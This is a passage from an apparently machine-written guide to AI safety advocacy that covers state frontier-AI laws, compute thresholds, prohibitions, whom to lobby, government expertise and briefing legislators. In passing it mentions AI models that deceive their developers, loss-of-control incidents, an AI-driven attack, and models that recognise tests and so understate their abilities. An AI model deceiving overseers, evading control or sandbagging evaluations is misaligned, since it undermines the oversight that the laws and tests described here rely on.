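Winter and Bullock also argue that the money hardly matters, because even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over. They leave out the possibility that the measure does harm. They also treat money as the main constraint, but legislators' time and engineers willing to work for a government salary are usually scarcer, so an advocate still has to choose which measures to ask for.

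They would start by getting better information to officials. Transparency requirements make companies publish information, so academics and campaigners can examine it too. Reporting requirements make companies send more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under President Biden, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

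Staff are another source of information, but most whistleblower laws protect them only if they report lawbreaking. Releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who warned the government about such a plan might have had no protection. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that protects employees who report any substantial and specific danger to the public.

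They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. Britain's institute gets roughly ten times the Center's funding. They want the government to write voluntary standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then require companies to meet them to win federal contracts. A government can't delay the release of a dangerous model if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy.

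Some critics worry that an agency with more power will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen. They reply that most of their measures give officials knowledge and staff, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. As a warning, they cite the dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

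That reply works well for testing and hiring, but less well for reporting, because a government that knows exactly what each laboratory can do also knows which one is worth taking over. Rules about who may see the reports, and for what purpose, would reduce this danger with few drawbacks.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed

The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois roughly follow this approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as the test bed for governing frontier models. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended RAISE Act.

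All three laws put their main duties on large frontier developers, which have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents.

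| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
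| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was tougher than the amended one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul said when she signed it that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

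Illinois added the audit requirement that advocates had failed to get in the other two states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that delaying the requirement until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law needs. Virginia has taken a smaller step with SB 384, which tells officials to study whether independent verification of AI companies would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

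None of these laws sets a safety standard. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own published plan can face a penalty, which gives its promises some legal force. But it can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and nothing in the law would have stopped the company from doing so.

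The penalties are small too. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Bad publicity probably worries these companies more, but incident reports are confidential. California's first anonymised summary of them is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028. So far the public has seen little of the evidence that was supposed to lead to better laws.

### How the 10²⁶ threshold aged

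Compute thresholds appealed to lawmakers because a company can estimate its computing needs before training begins. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By outside estimates, no model had yet used that many. California, New York and Illinois later used the same threshold.

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The laws count computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but this doesn't bring those models over the threshold, because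 Anthropic's figures already include the later stages, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Biden's order is no longer in force, but the state laws still apply. Under them, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a single model above the threshold. Kaplan wrote that "most" Claude models were below it, which implies that some were above, and one commenter on backslashN's post guessed that these included the largest. Anthropic therefore almost certainly still has to publish a safety plan.

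The gap is in the company's duties for each model. In California and New York, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold or report incidents that involve it, though SB 53 encourages companies to report such incidents. SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, but it protects only employees whose job is to handle the risk of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely follows the other states' definitions, so Illinois probably has the same gap.

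McCandlish said that relying on a computing-power threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have covered it either. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other incidents qualify only if they involve a catastrophe, stolen model weights that lead to injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An attack that only damaged a company's computers would probably not qualify, however much computing power the model had used. Advocates who want to hear about near misses would need to ask for a wider definition of an incident as well as a lower threshold.

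Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains its models more efficiently, a claim that also flatters a company about to sell shares. How long would the change help? Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would need 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴, three years later. Cutting the threshold tenfold would then keep pace for

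log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

If the requirement fell sixfold a year, the cut would last about 15 months. A legislature can hardly rewrite the law that often.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition instead. They point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Earlier versions of the bill would have let a regulator revise the definition, but its drafters probably added the fixed cost to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. An agency that can lower a threshold can also regulate companies that thought they were exempt, and US courts have recently limited how much power Congress may give agencies.

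None of the three states fully adopted the idea. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. New York's new AI office may add reporting requirements and will recommend updates from 2028, but the threshold is set in the statute. The EU went further by letting the Commission change its threshold without a new law. The EU's AI Act currently presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

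### Choosing a better trigger

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can know in advance that a definition covers it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. These are sensible tests for any trigger, but they leave out the most important one, how well the trigger corresponds to danger.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? |
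|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mostly | With difficulty, since companies keep it secret | Less each year |
| Training cost | Roughly | With difficulty | Less each year |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, for listed companies | Hardly |
| Measured ability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Best, if the tests work |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with company data | Partly |

A revenue test is useful for sparing small firms, and the three states use it that way. But a company counts as large only if it meets both the computing and the revenue tests, so the revenue test can only exclude companies. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties, even if it had the most dangerous model in the world.

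Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns tasks such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they hack. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures would help a government see whether progress was speeding up,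 but they provide little information about any one model.

Measured ability comes closest to what governments care about, and the American order of June 2026 applies this measure to hacking. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy notes that people with very different expectations about AI can support rules based on measured abilities, because the rules apply only if those abilities appear. It also warns that evaluations are "not on track" for the role such rules give them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which tests frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests could understate a model's abilities if it recognises the test or would do better with tools the testers lacked.

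It is probably safest to ask for a law that covers a model if it meets any one of several triggers. For example, the law could cover a model that used more than 10²⁵ operations or that showed a listed ability in a government test, and it could let an agency revise both triggers after public notice. A model that didn't meet one trigger might still meet the other. A revenue test could exempt small firms from routine paperwork, but it shouldn't exempt them from reporting a dangerous ability.

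A conditional rule also has to stay in force once complying becomes a burden. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, a conditional rule that no law required it to follow. If the trigger is set in law, companies are likely to lobby against it just before they reach it. The rule is harder to ignore quietly if the law names the official who decides, sets a deadline and makes the result public.

### When to ask for a prohibition

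People who want a halt think capacity alone is far too little. Suppose a government institute finds on Monday that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release the model on Friday. If the institute can only publish a warning, the release may go ahead anyway. Barnett and Scher's off switch would give the government the power to stop it. Amodei doesn't share their goal of a halt, but he wrote in June that measures meant to keep options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough".

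Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier AI had no realistic chance in the near future, and that even its supporters should back their measures in the meantime. They also doubt that a halt in democracies would lower the risk, since authoritarian states would continue. The claim that a treaty is unrealistic is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the July petition, but a campaign can still ask for both testing and a treaty.

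The Friday release shows that officials need not only capacity but also some power to act that a legislature has already approved. Winter and Bullock accept conditional rules as a flexible form of regulation, so they could support a narrow power to delay a model that fails a stated test. That would also meet part of the demand for an off switch. The two sides would still disagree about broad emergency powers, which a halt would need and which Winter and Bullock fear a government would abuse.

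Prohibitions can also become outdated or do harm. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made American manufacturers build copy protection into digital music recorders. Winter and Bullock write that personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete, because people could copy music without a recorder. They also blame overregulation of nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution, because countries burned coal instead. A ban on large training runs has the added problem that good models now need less computing power. backslashN worries that this undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. A commenter replied that it depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

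Supporters of a halt can fairly argue that a company could resume training after a mistaken ban, whereas nobody could undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. But a legal ban is slow to reverse, and Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Bans that the AI industry wants would also be slow to reverse. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, which in its early form would have lasted ten years with no federal rules to replace those laws. If it had passed, the laws in California, New York and Illinois would probably have had no force.

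Some prohibitions don't carry these risks. SB 53, for example, forbids companies from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers and from making misleading statements about those dangers. Both bans would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. A ban on training is a much bigger request, and it makes the most sense for someone who thinks AGI is close, expects rivals to comply, and has a workable way to lift the ban.

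### Asks for governments that have other priorities

Legislators in the three states were already interested in AI safety, but many others aren't. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describes three approaches. The first is to raise interest by giving officials or the public better arguments. The second is to accept the current level of interest and propose measures that also serve something the government already wants. The third is to prepare policies for the next time interest rises. Whittlestone thinks the field should pursue all three at once, though no single organisation could.

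The middle path matters most when choosing an ask. Whittlestone gives three examples:

- Using AI to develop vaccines faster supports economic growth and protects against engineered diseases.
- A government team that monitors AI can spot new commercial uses and foreign threats as well as dangerous models.
- Preparing for a crisis, such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on power stations, would pay off even if no more extreme danger ever appeared.

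Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be genuine. One check is whether the ministry would still want the measure if it thought AGI was fifty years away. A health ministry that has lost hospital records to ransomware would probably want to rehearse its response to a larger attack. It would have less reason to want a register of AI training runs, and an advocate who presented the register as a hospital security measure would deserve to lose the ministry's trust.

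The White House order of June 2026 suggests that appealing to shared aims can work even with an administration hostile to regulation, but the order's narrow focus on hacking shows the limit of this approach. An advocate who relies on it gets only the part of the policy that serves both sides' aims, and needs another way to address dangers that no ministry yet considers its responsibility.

Groups with different worries can cooperate in a similar way. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that people concerned about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned about AGI agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, since its drafters held very different views about where rights come from. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit cases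 where a shared practical problem is urgent and nobody will settle the underlying disagreement soon.

Stix and Maas's three historical cases are suggestive at best. In one, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to shared policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. In another, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to get politicians to take responsible development seriously. So few cases can't show that unity made the difference, and the treaty also needed two governments that wanted it.

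For AI, such a coalition could probably agree on whistleblower protection or more money for testing, but it would have much more trouble agreeing on definitions. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage suits people who fear catastrophes, but a hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants would never reach it. A coalition that asks for incident reporting should therefore settle early which incidents count, or any of its groups may later find that it campaigned for a law that doesn't cover its concerns.

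### A checklist for an ask

- Name the official or company that can grant the request, and the exact action, such as a budget line, a clause or a contract term.
- Estimate how long it will take to put in place, and compare that with the earliest date on which it might be needed.
- Write down the cost if AGI comes late and the benefit if it comes soon, then work out how likely early arrival must be for the ask to be worthwhile.
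- Read the definitions as a company's lawyer would. Check which recent models and incidents the text covers, and which it misses.
- If the measure depends on a trigger, say who measures it, what happens when a model reaches it, and who can change it without a new law.
- Give officials a way to act on what they learn, even if it is only a short power to delay a release.
- Include a review or expiry date, and limit who may use any sensitive information and for what purpose.
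- Find an aim the government already has that the measure would really serve, and drop the claim if it wouldn't.
- Decide in advance which parts can go in a compromise, and at what point the weakened version would be worse than nothing.

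## Choosing whom to approach and building expertise inside government

The official with the power to grant a request is often the wrong person to approach first. A minister may be able to delay the release of a dangerous model but have no time to learn why a delay matters, while a junior official has time to learn but can only write a memo. A small team can get to know a few dozen people well in a year. It must also decide how much of that year to spend getting knowledgeable people into government, which is slower but may do more good in the long run.

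### What makes someone worth approaching

Formal authority is easy to overestimate, and an hour with an adviser to a senator who has a lot of control over which bills advance may be worth more than an hour with most senators. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. They are two of the members of Congress most committed to this subject, but they couldn't schedule the vote themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same day that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar,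 Ted Cruz and John Thune were meanwhile negotiating an AI safety bill. Thune is the majority leader, who largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor, and Cruz chairs the committee that handles most technology bills.

A person's authority is of little use to a team if that person will soon leave the post. Peter Kyle ran Britain's technology department for 14 months before the prime minister moved him to another department in September 2025. A team that spent his first year in the job getting to know him would have had only two months left to work with him there. Civil servants usually stay longer than ministers, and a legislator with a safe seat may stay longer than either.

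Party is only a rough guide to openness. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members in June 2026 and found nearly 70% of the Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical. But someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still worry about losing control of it. A request for help from an office is a better sign. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a typical request from a staffer whose boss wants to do something on AI and has given no other instructions.

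A team should also find out how many others already reach the person. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, so another general briefing there probably adds less than it would have in 2023. But reports that an office has already been briefed enough can be wrong, so it's safer to ask the office whom it has heard from. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel Raphael Segerie recalls senior colleagues telling him that an institution was "already covered", which sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

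These considerations multiply. Someone with great authority and no interest is as poor a target as someone with great interest who leaves next month.

### Segerie's funnel and the count of Congress

Segerie thinks about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy, and about 1,000 others around them, such as cabinet advisers, legislative staff, think-tank researchers and journalists, shape what those people believe. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He doesn't think advocates can skip these people and go straight to President Trump, who is hard to reach and whose views he believes are roughly the average of his advisers'. Lower-level officials also decide whether laws get enforced.

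Segerie's estimate is a guess about scale by someone who has spent two years in these meetings, not a count of posts. It covers all of AI policy in every country. For a single request in one country, a team can list the relevant posts, and the list is often short. A proposal to let Britain's AI Security Institute delay a model's release might depend on the technology secretary, two or three political advisers, the civil servant in charge of the bill, the institute's director, someone at the Treasury and a few people in Downing Street.

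Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels:

- **Level 0:** they know that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- **Level 2:** they actively push for safety.
- **Level 3:** they champion it even when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

Segerie thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached Level 0. He counts roughly three people in Congress at Level 3, naming Hawley, Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders. A commenter proposed an eight-level ladder that separates privately worried people from those who have said so on the record, and Segerie agreed with it. The distinction is useful because a privately worried official may need allies or political cover more than another explanation of the risks.

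Segerie's count of 40 members of Congress comes from what he calls the AIPN tracker, which he says counts current members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. AIPN is probably the AI Policy Network, a Washington group that lobbies Congress on AGI and so has an interest in showing that attention to the subject is growing. Segerie later gave the figure as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) and placed these members at Level 0 or 1.

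A public remark can be very weak evidence of a politician's position. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda at a June 2025 hearing, telling Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asking him whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. A question like hers would presumably qualify for the tracker, but it mostly restates what Beall, a lobbyist, had just told her and doesn't show how she would vote.

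Two other counts used AI to read what members of Congress had said. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) had one model research every member and another score the results, for a few hundred dollars. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) had Claude grade members, then checked nearly all the senators himself and the House less thoroughly.

| Count | Date | What it includes | Members |
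|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January 2026 | Statements that take AGI seriously | About 20 |
| Segerie, from the AIPN tracker | Mid-2026 | Public discussion of AGI or loss of control | 40 |
| Amram | November 2026 | Statements that take catastrophic risk seriously | 162 in the next Congress (42 senators, 120 in the House) |

If Segerie's figure had kept doubling every five and a half months, it would have reached about 70 by mid-November. Amram's is more than twice that. Some of the difference is probably real, because warnings from Anthropic insiders alarmed many members in September (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). But Amram used different criteria and counted people who hadn't yet taken office, so the three numbers can't be read as a single trend. Classifications like these are also uncertain. When NOTUS wrote to members to check how it had classified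 them, anxious press officers called and emailed, and a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group.

The names on Roe's list are more useful than the totals. Of the 21 members listed as taking AGI seriously, seven were only or mostly concerned about losing a race to China. Someone who counted all 21 as progress through Segerie's funnel might brief people who would use the information to argue for going faster. A commenter on Roe's post also warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

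### A year for a team of three

Imagine a team of three in a country with a parliamentary government, such as Britain. Together they have about 660 working days a year. Research, writing and administration take up more than half of these, which leaves 300 days for working with officials and politicians. To compare targets, the team estimates

value per day = influence × chance of still being in post × chance of changing what they do ÷ days needed.

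Influence is scored on a scale where a minister gets 100. The chance of changing what someone does already takes into account how open that person is and what other advocates would achieve anyway. All the numbers are invented.

| Target | Influence | Chance of changing what they do | Days needed | In post after two years | Value per 100 days, AGI in two years | Value per 100 days, AGI in ten years |
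|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbench legislator | 2 | 25% | 10 | 90% | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Committee staffer | 10 | 20% | 20 | 60% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Regulator's technical lead | 20 | 20% | 30 | 80% | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Minister | 100 | 10% | 50 | 45% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

If AGI is two years away, the best person to approach is the regulator's technical lead, who can write a test or change a reporting form under the regulator's existing powers and will probably still be in the job when it matters. The minister is a close second, despite being hard to persuade and having about an even chance of leaving before then. A backbencher can ask a question in parliament or introduce a bill, but has little chance of passing one in time.

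Over ten years the order reverses, because some of these people will rise. Suppose that 20% of the backbenchers are still on the back benches by then and 10% have become ministers or committee chairs, with an influence of 50. Their average influence is

0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.4,

nearly all of it from the few who were promoted. The table assumes that 5% of staffers are in the same job and 15% have risen to a post worth 50, that the figures for technical leads are 30% and 10%, and that 5% of today's ministers are ministers.

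The team can't spend all 300 days on the top target, since a country may have only four technical leads who matter. A plan for AGI in two years might give 120 days to those four, 100 to two ministers and 80 to four committee staffers. A plan for ten years might give 150 days to 15 backbenchers, 120 to six staffers and 30 to one technical lead. Adding up the value of each plan gives:

| | AGI in two years | AGI in ten years |
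|---|---|---|
| Two-year plan | 26.6 | 16.2 |
| Ten-year plan | 17.2 | 32.1 |

If those are the only two possibilities, the two-year plan is better when the chance of early AGI is above about 63%. This threshold depends heavily on how many backbenchers are promoted, and falls to about 22% if only 3% are. So a team that wants to invest in backbenchers should pick ones who are likely to be promoted, and be wary of overestimating their chances.

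The model also leaves out the connections between targets. A committee staffer may be the easiest way to reach the chair, and a minister with a question about AI will probably ask the technical lead. It makes sense to get to know some of the people a minister would consult before asking the minister for a meeting.

### Putting experts where decisions happen

A funder can pay for people who already know the subject to work in or near government, rather than wait for a backbencher to gain influence. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, started early. In 2016 it estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. It was unsure which policies would help, so it began by funding people and institutions.

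In 2020, Open Philanthropy published a list that includes 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. Some supported individual scholars, such as Allan Dafoe, first at Yale and then at Oxford. Others went to Washington think tanks that officials already listened to, including the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center.

The grant with the clearest results was the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy committed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded at Georgetown University in January 2019. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research funding body, and he hired analysts who could read Chinese sources and work with large datasets. In 2021 several of them joined the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI and worked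 on the executive order of October 2023. Saif Khan, who had written CSET's studies of China's dependence on foreign chip-making equipment, went to the National Security Council. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

CSET wasn't the only source of that policy, since others in Washington had wanted tougher controls for years. It is also unclear whether the policy made AGI safer. It may have slowed a rival whose safety standards were a concern, or it may have convinced both governments that they were in a race. CSET's influence wasn't an accident, because Open Philanthropy had funded it partly for advice on competition between great powers. Still, a think tank can have a traceable effect on policy even when it is uncertain whether that effect is good or bad.

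Fellowships are cheaper and faster. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress does the same in congressional offices. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff, who, according to Hammond, are especially short of technical expertise. A fellow may be drafting questions for a hearing within weeks. But the results are hard to trace, because the work appears under a legislator's name and outsiders can't easily tell which parts the fellow wrote. Where alumni end up working is easier to track. Segerie says that about 150 of the roughly 400 alumni of ML4Good, a training programme he founded, now work in the field, some at the EU's AI Office and Britain's institute. He doesn't say how many would have got there without the programme.

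Legislatures can also hire their own experts. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports under a board split evenly between the parties. Transformer puts the office's final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, and quotes an estimate that a modern version would cost about $100 million. By comparison, Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a science and technology team since 2019, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment.

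The largest efforts have been inside the executive. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could hire people from AI companies. The US institute opened within a standards agency a few months later, and Congress gave it $10 million for 2024. The two institutes together tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. In 2025 the US institute, by then renamed, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

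That result is very easy to trace, because it consists of a flaw, a report and a repair. But it is small compared with stopping a dangerous release, which neither institute has the power to do. If AGI is two years away, someone with technical skills can probably do more good by joining one of these institutes now than by starting a fellowship programme whose first graduates will still be junior when AGI arrives.

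### Who pays for the experts

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the organisation that runs the Horizon Fellowship. Critics told him the network was pushing lawmakers to worry about an AI apocalypse at the expense of present harms such as discrimination. They also thought its favoured policies, especially licences for advanced models, would help the biggest companies. Open Philanthropy had given one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in another, Anthropic.

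That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order, including the reporting requirements for companies. By then, Matheny had left government to run RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological threats.

Horizon denied that it promoted a particular policy agenda, and RAND said that donors didn't influence its work. Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later gave examples of supporting people who disagree with them, though they weren't responding to Politico. They said that one group they had funded found that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, while RAND, which they had also funded, found that current models added little to the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that challenged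 its own views on AI risk.

These replies answer the charge that the donor dictates conclusions better than the charge that it sets the agenda. Both papers were about biological catastrophe rather than, say, biased hiring software. A fellow can steer an office towards the problems they know best without being told to, and a programme that recruits people interested in emerging technology will tend to produce offices with the same interest. The complaint about licences is weaker in hindsight, because Congress never passed a licensing requirement and OpenAI's own president now pays for campaigns against strict rules.

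The critics' case is also weaker because an office without fellows would still get company-sponsored briefings. In the same month as the RAND story, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, but he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for "brain power" when it could hire its own.

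Until Congress does so, funders can limit the problem by publishing who pays each fellow, drawing the money from several donors, and barring fellows from working on bills that would affect a donor's investments. This is also in the funders' interest, because a fellow whose advice looks bought is of little use to the office, and a hostile article can discredit a good proposal along with the people who wrote it.

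### How governments lose their experts

The 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required companies to report to the government. It also directed the standards agency to develop tests for AI systems and called for standards on screening orders for synthetic DNA, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Federal agencies had recruited more than 200 AI specialists under the order. When the administration began cutting staff in February 2025, new recruits were the easiest to dismiss because federal employees have fewer protections in their first year or two.

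In June 2025 the administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to focus more on promoting innovation (R Street Institute, *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, 2025). The Center kept its predecessor's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued to find flaws in their products. Agencies also kept the chief AI officers they had appointed under Biden's order. These parts were useful to an administration that wanted to adopt AI quickly. The compulsory reporting it disliked disappeared. But when the White House wanted models tested for hacking ability in June 2026, it let the National Security Agency, not the Center, decide which models to cover.

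Britain's institute fared better. It was less than a year old when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, but both main parties had already said they wanted it, and the new government kept it, renamed it and narrowed its focus to security. An American funder who had placed fellows only with Democrats would have lost most of their access in January 2025. That is a good reason to also support programmes like the Foundation for American Innovation's, even if their graduates favour lighter rules.

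Establishing an institution by law keeps a president from abolishing it by executive order, but Congress can still stop funding it. After Republicans won Congress in 1994 and sought to shrink the government, they cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

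## Briefing policymakers and what it achieves

Most legislators have no AI expert on their staff, so they learn about AI largely from whoever asks to meet them. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has published the fullest record of such meetings. It began briefing British parliamentarians in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and has since collected signatures quickly. It is much less clear whether the signatures lead to laws, and experiments on legislators suggest that some kinds of lobbying achieve very little.

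### From a cold email to a speech in Parliament

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes García Martínez's first months as a ControlAI adviser. She started with parliamentarians already interested in AI, which was slow and reached few people. Emailing members she didn't know to offer a 45-minute briefing worked better than she expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly any office can spare someone for a week to read about AI. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots.

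Many didn't answer the first or second email. García Martínez politely kept writing. She reports that nobody got angry and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she asks which colleague might also be interested, and asks for an introduction if she can't reach them herself.

Two advisers usually attend, and they prepare by reading what the member has said in Parliament. García Martínez starts by handing over a list of the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of the leading AI companies who signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If she opened by saying herself that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it on her own authority. Once the member has read the names, García Martínez explains why these people are worried. She avoids jargon and uses phrases that are easy to repeat, such as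 "grown, not built" to describe AI, because a politician who takes a position will have to defend it to constituents. She also brings press articles, which members often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll run with ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

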